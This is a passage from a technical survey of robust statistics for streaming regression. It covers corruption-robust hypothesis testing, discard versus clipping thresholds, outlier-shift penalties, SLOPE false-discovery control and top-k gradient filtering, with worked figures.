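Streaming also makes it harder to hide the updates from an adversary. The causal adversary from the first section sees past updates but not future ones, and it can tilt each false vector towards the sum so far. The length of that sum grows as the square root of the number of updates. If the false vectors are spread evenly over the stream, the attack has two-thirds of the effect it would have with full knowledge, so hiding only future updates gives little protection.

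The learner can also lose the advantage by discarding samples. Many robust methods remove some clean samples along with the suspicious ones. The test against an oblivious adversary needs the clean samples to be independent of the false ones, and they no longer are once the false ones affect which clean samples are kept. Canonne and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the sample at random. They use one half to find suspicious directions, then discard a vector from the other half only if it lies so far out in those directions that almost certainly no clean vector does.

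### Is robust testing as hard as estimation?

*Robust Testing in High-Dimensional Sparse Models* (George and Canonne, 2022) cites a common belief that robustness makes testing as hard as estimation. For means, the adaptive formula shows how far this is true. The term dε²/α⁴ equals (ε/α)² times the estimation count d/α². If ε stays at a fixed fraction of α while d grows, testing and estimation both need samples in proportion to d, and the clean test's √d advantage is gone. The constant of proportionality can still be small, since at ε = α/10 the formula gives a hundredth of the estimation count. If ε is below α/d^(1/4), testing keeps the full √d advantage.

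George and Canonne's own theorem on means has the same limitation. They assume that at most s of the d coordinates of μ are nonzero and that the learner doesn't know which. On clean data, the number of samples needed for testing grows with s until s reaches √d, then stays at √d/α². For constant ε and α, they prove that a robust test needs at least about s log(d/s) samples, which keeps growing with s and matches the number needed for estimation. But their proof multiplies this bound by (ε/α)⁴, which is 1/10,000 at ε = α/10, so the theorem doesn't show that rare corruption greatly increases the number of samples needed for testing.

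The same pattern appears in data that are not normally distributed. Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, study samples that each fall into one of m categories. The learner either tests whether the category frequencies match a reference or estimates them, against an adaptive adversary. For clean data, the smallest detectable error in total variation distance is m^(1/4)/√n, and the estimation error is √(m/n). With 10,000 categories and a million samples, these are 0.01 and 0.1, respectively.

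Corrupting a fraction ε of the samples adds ε to the estimation error and ε + √(mε/n) + (mε²/n)^(1/4) to the testing error. With 1% of the samples corrupted, the estimation error rises from 0.1 to 0.11 and the testing error from 0.01 to about 0.06, so testing's advantage falls from tenfold to less than twofold. When n is larger than m, corruption begins to noticeably raise the testing error at about √n corrupted samples, or 1,000 in a million. This agrees with the threshold for normal means.

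### Testing regression coefficients

In regression, the learner can check whether b is correct by tracking the average squared residual and ignoring the covariates, a method with no counterpart in testing a mean. When the covariates are standard normal, the residuals have variance 1 if b is correct and 1 + α² if it is off by α. The average squared residual has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), so detecting an increase of α² takes about 1/α⁴ updates, however many coefficients there are.

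The clean count that George and Canonne derive from earlier work is the cheaper of this test and one that uses the covariates. When at least √d of the coefficients may be displaced, it is

min(√d/α², 1/α⁴).

For d = 10,000 coefficients and α = 0.1, the covariate test and the variance test would each need 10,000 updates. With a million coefficients and the same α, the covariate test would need 100,000 updates, but the variance test would still need only 10,000.

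The variance test suits a stream because it stores only one running average, but it requires a known noise variance and is easy to attack. For α = 0.1, the variance rises from 1 to 1.01. By the previous section's calculation for shifted means, an adversary who replaces about 0.24% of the residuals can make them look exactly as they would with a variance of 1.

George and Canonne make the false updates cancel the signal in order to defeat tests that also use the covariates. In a clean stream, the average of residual × x equals the displacement vector, which lets a learner find it. In their construction, the relation between residual and covariates is reversed in a fraction ε of the updates and made (1 − ε)/ε times as strong. At ε = 0.01, one update in a hundred, 99 times as strong and of opposite sign, cancels the other 99. The average is then zero, so the gradients for plain SGD started at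 b would also average zero and would not tend to move it towards β.

The false updates are extreme along the displacement vector, but they are hard to detect because the learner doesn't know that vector's direction. In the corresponding construction for means, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the false vectors are centred 9.9 standard deviations from zero along μ, yet in 10,000 dimensions this raises their typical length only from 100 to 100.5. The test needs more data because it has to search through many possible directions to find them.

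From this construction, George and Canonne prove that a robust test of a regression vector with at most s nonzero coefficients needs at least about

min(s log d, 1/α⁴)

updates. The theorem assumes that ε is a small constant fraction of α and that s = d^(1−δ) for some δ between 0 and 1. It already holds under Huber contamination, so it applies to stronger adversaries too. But the construction changes the covariates, so it does not cover a learner that measures them itself.

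George and Canonne conclude that testing in regression requires significantly more samples when the test must be robust. Their bound supports this less well than it seems to, because it exceeds the clean count by at most a factor of log d. For s ≥ √d, if √d is at least 1/α², the clean count is 1/α⁴, and the bound can't exceed that. If √d is smaller than 1/α², the clean count is √d/α², which is larger than d, while the bound is at most s log d, and therefore at most d log d. For d = 5,000 and α = 0.1, the clean count is about 7,100 and the bound is at most 10,000. The factor is also at most log d for smaller s.

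A lower bound of s log d/α², in line with the number of samples estimation needs, would establish a substantial gap when √d is well below 1/α². The proof reaches that rate in only one of its two cases. The 1/α⁴ limit comes from the construction, which leaves the variance of the residuals at 1 + α², so the variance test still works. An adversary that also disguised the variance might force a higher sample count. The results on means remain the better evidence that a robust alarm for regression coefficients needs many samples once ε is a sizable fraction of α.

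### When the learner misjudges ε

All of these tests need some idea of ε. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) examine how a wrong value affects the number of samples needed in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. They use the simplest setting, where the learner must choose between two fully specified distributions, p and q. For regression, this would be like knowing the exact displacement that an attacker wants to cause.

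A learner that knows the direction of the displacement can project each vector onto it and test a single number. This takes about 1/α² samples on clean data, or 100 instead of 10,000 for α = 0.1. Vallinayagam and colleagues restate a standard result that if ε is at most a quarter of the total variation distance between p and q, a robust test needs at most about the inverse square of that distance in samples. For two normal distributions whose means differ by a small α, the distance is about 0.4α, so corruption of up to α/10 raises the sample count by only a constant factor.

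Other pairs of distributions behave much worse. Without corruption, telling p from q takes about 1/h² samples, where h² is the Hellinger divergence, the sum over all outcomes of (√p − √q)². The square roots give great weight to a rare outcome that only one of the distributions produces. Vallinayagam and colleagues build an example around such an outcome. In one version, outcomes A, B and C have probabilities 0.4999, 0.50008 and 0.00002 under p, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 under q. A single C proves that the data come from p, under which C appears about once in 50,000 samples. The differences in A and B are far harder to detect.

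Now suppose the adversary can replace a fraction ε of the outcomes. It removes some Cs when the data come from p and inserts some when they come from q. At ε = 0.001%, C is equally common in both cases, so only A and B distinguish them. The table gives 1/h² for the hardest pair of distributions the adversary can produce.

| ε | 0 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, up to a constant factor | 50,000 | 370,000 | 9.4 million | 156 million |

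The last step raises ε by a ninth and multiplies the number of samples by about 17. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that such jumps can occur even when the relative change in ε shrinks to zero, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. But corruption below h²/9 (about 0.0002% here) raises the clean count by at most a constant factor, and a change in ε of order ε² also raises the number of samples by at most a constant factor.

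A learner that knows only a range for ε has to design its test for the top of the range. If the true value is 0.0009% and the learner allows for 0.001%, it collects about seventeen times as many samples as it needed. Guessing too low is worse. The optimal robust test, which Huber found in 1965, caps each likelihood ratio and adds up the logarithms. Suppose the learner sets the caps for ε = 0.0005%. The test then assumes that C makes up at most 0.0005% of the data under q and at least 0.0015% under p, so it counts each C as three-to-one evidence for p. If the true ε is 0.001%, the adversary can make C appear at a rate of 0.001% under q, which is enough for the evidence from C to slightly outweigh the evidence from A and B. The sum then drifts towards p although q is true, so collecting more data makes the wrong answer more certain.

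This danger is greatest for an alarm that relies on rare, revealing observations, because a few false updates can imitate or erase them. An alarm that relies on small shifts across many ordinary observations, as when distinguishing two normal distributions, is much more stable.

Vallinayagam and colleagues also find that when p and q are known, hiding the samples from the adversary barely reduces the number needed. An adaptive adversary that corrupts a fraction ε forces about the same sample count as an oblivious one that corrupts a slightly larger fraction. Mean testing differs because the direction of μ is unknown. The learner therefore has to add up noise from all d dimensions, and an adaptive adversary can see that noise and exploit it.

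In mean testing, Canonne and colleagues point out that the learner can calculate the largest ε its test can tolerate from n, d and α, so it doesn't need to guess ε exactly. With 20,000 vectors, d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the adaptive formula gives about 1.4%. If the true ε may be higher, the learner has to collect more data or detect only larger displacements.

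## Choosing a discard threshold: false discards and missed attacks

An alarm can signal that the estimate is off, but the learner still needs a rule for how much each incoming update may move it. Under the two rules in the first section, the learner either discards an update whose residual exceeds τσ or clips the residual to τσ. Lowering τ lets less of an attack through but wastes more clean data. We can calculate both effects when the noise is Gaussian.

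### What the threshold costs

In the simplest regression, used again here, the only covariate equals 1 and β is the mean of the responses. All quantities are in units of σ. Least squares chooses the b at which the residuals sum to zero. A discarding learner chooses the b at which the residuals no larger than τ sum to zero, and a clipping learner chooses the b at which the clipped residuals sum to zero. Discarding can have several solutions, and the figures below are for the one near β. SGD with small steps ends up near the same value if it starts close enough, because its steps cancel there.

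Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. A fraction P = 2Φ(τ) − 1 of clean residuals lies within τ of zero, so the false-discard rate is 1 − P, or 2(1 − Φ(τ)). The average squared residual, with each discarded update counted as zero, is A = P − 2τφ(τ).

Under discarding, the sum of the kept residuals has variance nA. The effect on b depends on how much the sum changes with b. If b rises by a small amount δ, every kept residual falls by δ, which lowers the sum by nPδ. But the rise in b also changes which updates are kept. It adds about nφ(τ)δ updates with residuals near τ and removes as many with residuals near −τ, which raises the sum by 2nτφ(τ)δ. The sum therefore falls by only nAδ, so b has variance nA/(nA)² = 1/(nA), compared with 1/n for least squares.

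Clipping keeps every update in the sum. The sum falls by nPδ, and its variance is n(A + τ²(1 − P)) because each clipped update contributes τ².

False updates add bias. Each of the εn false updates can add at most τ to the sum, and b then moves until the sum is zero again. For small ε, the worst-case bias is therefore ετ/A for discarding and ετ/P for clipping. In summary:

| | Discarding | Clipping |
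|---|---|---|
| Variance, relative to least squares | 1/A | (A + τ²(1 − P))/P² |
| Worst-case bias | ετ/A | ετ/P |

The values for three common thresholds are:

| τ | Clean updates beyond τ | Variance, discarding | Variance, clipping | Bias, discarding | Bias, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.35 | 1.01 | 2.7ε | 2.1ε |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.03 | 1.0004 | 3.1ε | 3.0ε |
| 4 | 0.006% | 1.001 | 1.00001 | 4.0ε | 4.0ε |

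Discarding at τ = 2 gives a variance factor of 1.35, so the learner needs 35% more clean updates for the same accuracy, even though it discards only 4.6% of them. The discarded clean updates carry 26% of the total squared residual, and the estimate is less constrained without them. Clipping at the same threshold requires only 1% more clean updates, because a clipped update still moves b in the right direction.

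Comparing the two rules at equal efficiency on clean data is fairer. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) notes that Huber recommended clipping at 1.345, which gives 95% of the efficiency of least squares. Discarding reaches 95% at about τ = 2.8. At these thresholds, the worst-case bias is 1.6ε for clipping and 2.9ε for discarding.

Lowering the discard threshold further doesn't close this gap. The worst-case bias of discarding reaches its minimum of 2.69ε at about τ = 2.15, then rises at lower thresholds because A shrinks faster than τ. The worst-case bias of clipping keeps falling towards 1.25ε as τ approaches zero, where clipping becomes the median, which has a variance factor of 1.57.

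These biases apply when the adversary can't choose which clean updates to overwrite. An adaptive adversary can overwrite updates that have residuals near −τ with updates that have residuals near τ, which roughly doubles the bias. For the median, this gives a bias of 2.5ε, which equals the error floor found earlier for this problem. So when the fraction of false updates is small, no rule has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

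### Crude outliers and informed attackers

The worst-case attack requires more knowledge against discarding than against clipping. Under clipping, a residual of 1,000 does exactly as much harm as one just above the threshold τ, so the adversary doesn't need to know τ. Discarding ignores both, so the adversary has to place its residuals just below τ to do harm, which requires knowing τ and the current estimate fairly well. If τ is 2.8 and the adversary aims for 2.9, the attack fails.

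The next table gives the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, for a stream of a million updates. The errors are multiplied by n, so clean least squares scores 1. The first two columns of results assume the worst false values for each rule. The last column assumes 1,000 false responses, all enormous and with the same sign.

| Rule | 100 false, worst case | 1,000 false, worst case | 1,000 false, enormous |
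|---|---|---|---|
| Discard beyond 2 | 1.43 | 8.7 | 1.35 |
| Discard beyond 3 | 1.13 | 10.6 | 1.03 |
| Discard beyond 4 | 1.16 | 17.0 | 1.00 |
| Clip at 2 | 1.05 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Clip at 3 | 1.09 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Clip at 4 | 1.16 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

A score of 5.4 means the million updates are worth about as much as 185,000 clean ones. Against crude outliers, discarding beyond 3 loses only 3%, and it beats clipping at 2 once there are about 70 outliers. That advantage depends on the outliers pointing the same way. If a faulty sensor produces 1,000 enormous errors with random signs, they mostly cancel after clipping, and clipping at 2 scores about 1.01.

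In 2002, Gervini and Yohai proposed a cutoff that adapts to the number of outliers, and Yu and colleagues describe how it works. Starting from a robust fit, the learner counts the absolute residuals above each threshold beyond 2.5 and subtracts the count that a normal distribution predicts. It takes the largest surplus as the number of outliers and discards that many updates, starting with the largest residuals. In a clean stream of a million, about 12,400 residuals exceed 2.5, but the surplus is typically around a hundred, so the learner discards about that many updates instead of 12,400. The loss of efficiency vanishes as n grows.

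But an informed attacker can exploit this cutoff. If the attacker places 1,000 false residuals at 2.6, the learner correctly finds a surplus of about 1,000, but it then discards the 1,000 largest residuals, which lie beyond about 3.3 and are all clean, and keeps every false update.

### The number of false updates that changes the choice

A discarding learner does better with τ = 3 at k = 100 and with τ = 2 at k = 1,000, and the two thresholds are equally good at k ≈ 380. The total error depends on k only through k/√n, so for any large n the crossover is at about 0.38√n, or 3,800 false updates in a stream of 100 million. When k is well below √n, most of the error comes from noise and the learner should avoid discarding clean data, but when k is well above √n, most of it comes from bias and a lower threshold is better even though it discards more clean data.

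For clipping, the best threshold moves a long way over this range. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Consequences of Higher Order Asymptotics for the MSE of M-estimators on Neighborhoods*, tabulates it for the mean of normal data. For a million updates, his large-sample values are:

| False updates | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best clipping threshold | 1.95 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Worst-case error × n | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.96 |

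With 1,000 false updates, the best rule therefore clips two-thirds of the clean residuals. It scores 2.96, against 5.4 for clipping at 2 and about 8.5 for the best discard threshold. Kohl, Ruckdeschel and Rieder (2009) state the general theorem behind this in *Infinitesimally Robust Estimation in General Smoothly Parametrized Models*. When contamination shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a clipped rule minimizes the worst-case sum of variance and squared bias among all estimators that behave, in large samples, like an average of one contribution per update. Discard rules belong to this class, so none can beat the best clipping rule in the worst case.

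A learner rarely knows k, but not knowing it adds little to the error. Ruckdeschel finds that clipping at about 0.7 keeps the worst-case error within 18% of the best achievable, whatever k/√n is. However, the error is about 18% above the best achievable even when nobody attacks. If the learner knows k to within a factor of three, a suitable threshold reduces the maximum excess to about 9%. *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness* (2013) reports a limit of 12.5% for the same range of uncertainty across several models, and concludes that estimating the amount of contamination has little benefit.

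The number of false updates that can go undetected among clean ones also scales with √n. A clean stream of a million contains about 22,750 residuals above 2, with a standard deviation of about 150. An extra 100 is well within that variation, while an extra 1,000 is almost seven standard deviations too many. Ruckdeschel gives the general result that, for any fixed region of residuals, a test can't reliably detect contamination that shrinks faster than 1/√n, but detects it almost without error if it shrinks more slowly. He quotes Huber's view that robust methods exist above all for deviations near or below this limit.

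Each such deviation can be small. Kohl and colleagues calculate how large a false value must be before the classical estimator's error exceeds the robust estimator's worst-case error. With 1,000 false updates in a million, this is a residual of only 1.4, based on Ruckdeschel's values. About one clean residual in twelve is larger than that, so no sensible discard threshold would catch the false ones.

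With d covariates instead of one, the variance grows in proportion to d, but the squared bias does not, because all the false updates together push the estimate in a single direction. The first section's error formula then gives √(dn) in place of √n. For d = 20 and a million updates, √(dn) is about 4,500.

This is a rough guide, because an adversary that chooses which responses to falsify can pick the updates with the largest covariates. A standard normal covariate has an average size of 0.8 along any one direction, but the largest 0.1% average 3.55, so each false response there does over four times as much harm. This effect grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* (2019) proves that clipping still achieves an error of √(s/n) + k/n, up to a logarithmic factor, when the covariates are Gaussian, an adversary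 falsifies k responses and only s coefficients are nonzero.

### When the current fit is wrong

These figures assume that the learner's estimate is already close to β. If β changes so that the predictions are off by 4σ, clean residuals are centred on 4σ and a 3σ rule discards 84% of them. The remaining 16% understate the change, because they are the ones whose noise happens to bring them closer to the old predictions.

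When predictions are off by 4σ after β changes, the average residual that a clean update applies towards the new β is 0.39σ with discarding, 2.92σ with clipping and 4σ with least squares. When they are off by 6σ, the average is 0.004σ with discarding and still 3.0σ with clipping, so the discarding learner recovers about 800 times more slowly than the clipping learner. For practical purposes, the discarding learner doesn't recover, while the clipping learner reaches the new β but takes longer than least squares.

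A learner that discards updates can still detect a problem by counting its discards. On clean data, a 3σ rule rejects 0.27% of updates, so if at most 1% of updates are corrupted, the total should be no more than about 1.3%. A rejection rate of 84% therefore can't come from the attack alone, and it suggests that the estimate is wrong rather than the updates. The learner could switch to clipping until the rate returns to normal, or use existing online learning methods to adjust τ as it learns.

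The estimate of σ can fail in a similar way. If 1,000 residuals in a million equal 1,000, the ordinary standard deviation is 31.6 instead of 1. A rule that discards beyond three estimated standard deviations then has a limit of 95, so another group of false residuals at 90 passes. Statisticians call this masking, because some outliers hide others. The opposite effect is swamping, where outliers shift the fit so far that clean updates look false. A scale estimate based on the median absolute residual avoids the inflated estimate of σ, because 1,000 extreme values in a million barely move the median.

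### One extra parameter per update

Discarding and clipping look like different strategies, one of which locates false updates while the other tolerates them. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, derive both from the same model. They give each update its own shift γᵢ, which is zero if the update is clean:

yᵢ = ⟨xᵢ, β⟩ + γᵢ + noise.

This model has n + d unknowns and only n data points, so without a further condition it could fit anything by setting every γᵢ equal to the response. She and Owen therefore charge a penalty for nonzero shifts. With a penalty proportional to the absolute value, the learner minimizes

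½ Σ(yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, β⟩ − γᵢ)² + λ Σ|γᵢ|

over β and all the shifts together.

For a fixed β, each shift depends only on its own residual r. If |r| ≤ λ, the best shift is zero, because raising it would add more to the penalty than it saves in squared error. The cost is then r²/2. If r exceeds λ, it pays to raise the shift until the unexplained part has fallen to λ, so γ = r − λ and the cost is

λ²/2 + λ(r − λ) = λr − λ²/2.

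Negative residuals work the same way. The loss is therefore quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, which is Huber's loss. Its slope is the residual clipped at ±λ. With λ = 3, a residual of 10 splits into a shift of 7 and a remainder of 3, and only the remainder affects the coefficients.

If the penalty is instead a constant λ²/2 for every nonzero shift, a larger shift adds no further penalty, so the learner can let the shift absorb the whole residual. This lowers the objective when r²/2 > λ²/2, or |r| > λ. The update then has no influence on β, so the learner has discarded it.

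She and Owen prove that the same correspondence holds for a whole family of penalties. In each case, the shift absorbs part of the residual, and only the remainder affects the coefficients. To compute either version, the learner alternates between fitting least squares to the responses minus the current shifts and recalculating each shift from the new residuals. This produces both an estimate of β and a list of suspected corrupted updates, those with nonzero shifts, so the same computation detects corruption and tolerates it. In a stream, a learner that calculates each shift once, from its current estimate, and takes a gradient step with the remainder is clipping or discarding exactly as in the first section.

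The problem is easier to solve with the absolute-value penalty, which makes it convex, so the starting point isn't crucial. With the flat penalty, the problem is not convex, and the alternation can end at a poor solution. She and Owen normally start from a separate robust fit, but they warn that computing time for the most robust of these fits grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so that 15 is already large.

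But the convex version fails when false updates have extreme covariates. Each update's pull on the coefficients is its clipped residual times x, and clipping doesn't limit x. A few such updates can drag the fit towards themselves until their residuals are small. She and Owen demonstrate this on a standard artificial dataset of 75 observations, in which the first ten are false, the next four are clean, and all fourteen have unusual covariates. The convex version flags the four clean ones and misses all ten false ones, and changing λ doesn't fix this. The discarding version flags all ten false ones and no others. Median regression failed in the same way in the first section, and Yu and colleagues point out that every rule whose pull never decreases as the residual grows has this weakness.

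She and Owen also compared the discarding version with four established methods in simulations with 1,000 observations and 15 coefficients. With 200 false responses, shifted by 5σ and placed at the more extreme of two covariate settings, their method missed 0.4% of the false observations and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. The widely used MM-estimator missed 96% of the false observations. It also starts from a robust fit, but it reduces the influence of large residuals to zero gradually instead of all at once. All the false observations in this simulation share one covariate vector and one shift, so the results don't show how She and Owen's method would perform against an adversary that knows its threshold.

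They consider masking worse than swamping because a missed outlier can distort the fit badly, while a false discard usually only wastes data. This is reasonable for gross errors. For false residuals close to the threshold, the earlier table shows that the balance depends on k/√n. With 100 false updates in a million, a discarding learner that lowers τ from 3 to 2 loses more to false discards than it gains in protection.

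### Controlling the share of clean updates among the suspects

Someone who has to inspect flagged updates, or hold a data supplier responsible for them, needs most of those updates to be corrupted. The false-discard rate is the share of clean updates that are flagged, so it doesn't measure the share of flagged updates that are clean. If 100 of a million updates are corrupted and easy to spot, a 3σ rule flags all 100 along with about 2,700 clean ones, so 96% of the flagged updates are clean. At τ = 4, 39% are still clean, and reducing this to 5% takes a τ of about 4.55. If 1,000 updates were corrupted, 4.04 would be enough, so the right threshold depends on how many updates are corrupted, which the learner doesn't know.

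The false discovery rate is the expected share of clean updates among those flagged. To control it, Virouleau, Guilloux and colleagues (2017), in *High-Dimensional Robust Regression and Outliers Detection with SLOPE*, keep the model with one shift per update but replace the single penalty λ with a decreasing series. SLOPE, short for sorted L-one penalized estimation, ranks the shifts by size and applies the largest penalty to the largest shift. For a target rate q, the i-th penalty is based on

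λᵢ = σΦ⁻¹(1 − iq/(2n)).

The penalty for the ith shift is set at the level that about iq clean residuals exceed by chance. For a million updates and q = 5%, the penalties start at 5.5σ, then fall to 4.6σ for the hundredth shift and 4.1σ for the thousandth. If 100 residuals stand out, about five clean residuals would exceed the effective threshold, and if 1,000 stand out, about fifty would. Because the threshold adjusts to the number that stand out, the learner doesn't have to know k.

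Virouleau and colleagues prove that, with slightly larger penalties, the false discovery rate is at most q in the limit of large n and the share of false updates found approaches 1. The number of false updates must grow with n, but not too fast, and no covariate may be extreme. The shifts must also be very large, each at least about 88σ for a million updates with the constants in the proof. A fixed threshold would easily separate shifts of that size from noise.

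Their simulations are more encouraging. With 5,000 observations, 20 coefficients and shifts of only about 4.1σ, SLOPE was the only method they tested that kept the false discovery rate at its target, and it found nearly as many of the shifted observations as any other method. They also added eight women as outliers to data on the driving distance and accuracy of 197 male golfers. SLOPE flagged all eight women and two unusual men, while the convex version of She and Owen's method missed some of the women.

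Sorting the penalties can also improve the coefficient estimates. *Outlier-robust sparse/low-rank least-squares regression and robust matrix completion* (2020) uses a sorted version of Huber's loss to handle false responses, and in its simulations this is sometimes more accurate than the ordinary version.

A threshold high enough to flag few genuine updates is a poor one for fitting. With 1,000 false updates in a million, clipping at 4.55 would give a worst-case score of about 22, compared with 5.4 for clipping at 2. The learner can use separate thresholds, clipping at 2 or lower when it updates the coefficients and reporting only the updates beyond 4.55.

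These thresholds lie far out in the tail, where real noise is often not Gaussian. Conformal methods avoid the Gaussian assumption by comparing each residual with residuals from a separate set of updates known to be clean. The p-value is roughly the share of clean residuals that are at least as large. All the p-values depend on the same clean set, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why standard procedures can still control the false discovery rate. These methods need a lot of clean data. Flagging 100 updates in a million at q = 5% requires p-values of about 0.000005, which are impossible to get with fewer than about 200,000 clean updates.

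A learner might instead flag updates with a low threshold and then test each suspect. An ordinary test would be misleading because the learner chose the suspects for their large residuals. Suppose it flags everything beyond 3 and tests a residual of 3.2. The ordinary p-value of 0.0014 overstates the evidence of corruption, because every flagged residual has a p-value below 0.0027, even in a clean stream. About half of clean residuals beyond 3 also exceed 3.2, so the correct p-value, given that the learner flagged the update, is 0.51.

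The calculation is this easy only if the learner knows β. If it fits the coefficients to the same data, whether it flags one update depends on all the others. *Conditional Selective Inference for Robust Regression and Outlier Detection* (Tsukurimichi, Inatsu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute the corrected p-value after median regression or Huber regression. Its method traces how the set of suspects changes as the tested residual varies, and compares the residual only with values that would have led to the same set. A simpler alternative corrects for every set of suspects the learner could have chosen. With five suspects among 100 updates, there are about 75 million such sets, so only a very large residual would remain significant.

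## Filtering large gradients while learning online

The thresholds in the previous section were multiples of the noise level σ, so the learner needed to know σ, and discarding worked badly while the estimate was poor. A filter can instead set its threshold from earlier gradients. The theory of such filters comes from online learning, which assumes no probability model for the data and judges a learner by its regret.

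Each update has a loss that depends on the coefficients, such as half the squared residual. The learner incurs the loss of its estimate just before the update arrived. Its regret is the total of these losses minus the total for the best fixed coefficients. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) defines robust regret, which counts only the clean updates in both totals. A learner with small robust regret predicts the clean responses almost as well as the best fixed coefficients do, without being told which updates are clean.

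### The top-k filter

The filter of van Erven and colleagues uses only the norm, or length, of each gradient, which for squared error is |residual| × ‖x‖. The user supplies k, the maximum number of corrupted updates to tolerate. The filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest norms so far, initially all zeros. When an update's norm is larger than the smallest entry on the list, it replaces that entry. The filter then discards the update if its norm exceeds twice the list's new smallest entry. Otherwise it passes the update to an ordinary online learner such as SGD.

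Here is a run with k = 2, in which the norms 50 and 2.9 come from corrupted updates:

| Norm | Update | List afterwards | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | discard |
| 1.5 | clean | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0 | discard |
| 1 | clean | 1, 1, 1.5 | 2 | accept |
| 50 | corrupted | 1, 1.5, 50 | 2 | discard |
| 2.5 | clean | 1.5, 2.5, 50 | 3 | accept |
| 2.9 | corrupted | 2.5, 2.9, 50 | 5 | accept |

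The filter discards two clean updates while the list fills up, blocks the gradient of size 50, and lets the one of size 2.9 through. It stores only k + 1 numbers, and each update takes at most about log k steps.

The filter also works when the starting estimate is poor. When SGD starts from b = 0 on the ten-update stream from the first section, with the third response changed to 1,000, it ends at 9.2 without a filter and at 2.02 with the filter set to k = 1. On the clean stream, the filter discards the first and third updates and SGD again ends at 2.02, whereas discarding every update with a residual above 0.9 left the estimate at 0.03.

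The drawback is that early gradients stay on the list. They are large because the estimate is poor at first, and they keep the limit high after it has improved. By the tenth update, a false gradient of norm 18.7 would pass and move b by 1.87. Clipping at 3σ would limit that movement to 0.09.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

The guarantee involves two quantities. D is the largest distance between any two coefficient vectors the learner may choose, so the theorem needs a bounded region. G is the largest norm among the clean gradients, which the learner doesn't have to know. If the underlying learner has regret at most B(2G) when no gradient is longer than 2G, then van Erven and colleagues prove that with the filter

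robust regret ≤ B(2G) + 4DG(k + 1).

The bound holds for any convex loss, including squared error, and whatever the size of the false gradients.

The proof starts from the list, which has k + 1 entries. At most k updates are corrupted, so once the zeros have been replaced, at least one entry comes from a clean update. The smallest entry is therefore at most G, and the filter never accepts a gradient longer than 2G. The underlying learner's guarantee bounds its total regret on all the updates it receives, including corrupted ones, which can make that total lower than its regret on the clean updates. Each corrupted update that passes the filter can lower the total by at most 2DG, so k of them can lower it by at most 2DGk.

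A false discard costs at most D times the norm of the lost gradient. The number of false discards has no fixed limit. If clean norms run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, the filter with k = 2 discards every one. But the total cost stays bounded because of the factor of two in the rule. After k + 1 updates with norms between G/2 and G, every entry on the list exceeds G/2, and from then on the filter accepts anything up to G. So it discards at most k + 1 clean gradients in that range, at most k + 1 between G/4 and G/2, and so on down. Their norms add up to at most

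(k + 1)(G + G/2 + G/4 + …) = 2G(k + 1),

so false discards cost at most 2DG(k + 1). In the table, D times 1 + 1.5 limits the loss from false discards to 2.5D, and the one missed attack can hide 2.9D. The theorem allows 30D, so it is quite loose here.

Instead of filtering, one could run a separate learner for every possible set of k corrupted updates and combine their predictions. Van Erven and colleagues point out that existing ways of combining them would add regret of order √(kn log(n/k)). For k = 100 and n = 1,000,000 updates, that is about 30,000, while the filter's 4(k + 1) is 404.

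### How many false updates are free

For general convex losses, the underlying learner can be SGD with steps that shrink as the squared gradient norms accumulate. This version badly needs a filter. After 100 gradients of norm 1, a single gradient of norm 1,000 makes all later steps about 100 times smaller. With the filter, the robust regret is at most

2DG(√n + 2k + √k + 2).

On clean data the leading term is 2DG√n, so corruption has little effect on the bound until k approaches √n. With a million updates, k = 100 raises the bound by 21%, and k = 500 doubles it. Suppose the target is an average robust regret of at most 0.01DG per update. With plain SGD on clean data, the bound guarantees this after 40,000 updates. With the filter, it takes about 50,000 updates when allowing for 10 corrupted ones, 108,000 for 100 and 556,000 for 1,000.

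A learner whose estimates aren't confined to a bounded region can clip large gradients instead of discarding them. Zhang and Cutkosky shorten any gradient longer than a known length G to G, and add a penalty that keeps the estimate from growing out of control. Their regret against coefficients u is about ‖u‖G(√n + k), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a lower bound of the same form. If the learner doesn't know G, the upper bound increases by (‖u‖² + G²)k. Their simulation shows why the penalty is necessary. An algorithm whose estimates can grow exponentially received 400 gradients, 20 of them with the sign reversed. The reversed gradients drove the estimate far from its target, and no limit on length would have stopped them because they were no longer than the true ones.

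Regret can be much smaller when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. Regret on clean data then grows only as (G²/μ) log n, but the filter's overhead still grows in proportion to k. The overhead therefore outgrows the clean-data regret once there are more than about log n false updates, which is around 14 for a million updates, ignoring constants.

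That result doesn't apply directly to regression with several coefficients. The loss ½(y − ⟨x, b⟩)² from a single update stays the same when b moves at right angles to x. For example, if x = (1, 0), the second coefficient can take any value without changing the loss. The average loss over a group of updates curves in every direction only if the group contains at least d well-spread updates. The learner could treat each group of d or more updates as one, but then a single false update would corrupt the whole group.

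Other results depend on the size of the corruption rather than the number of corrupted updates. In *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022), the learner combines K candidate predictors under a strongly convex loss, a setting that includes regression with falsified responses. The regret bound for clean data still holds, up to constants, if the sum of the squared corruptions is at most order log K. With 1,000 candidates, log K is about 7, which would allow one corruption of size 2.6 or 700 of size 0.1.

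### Why the overhead must grow with k

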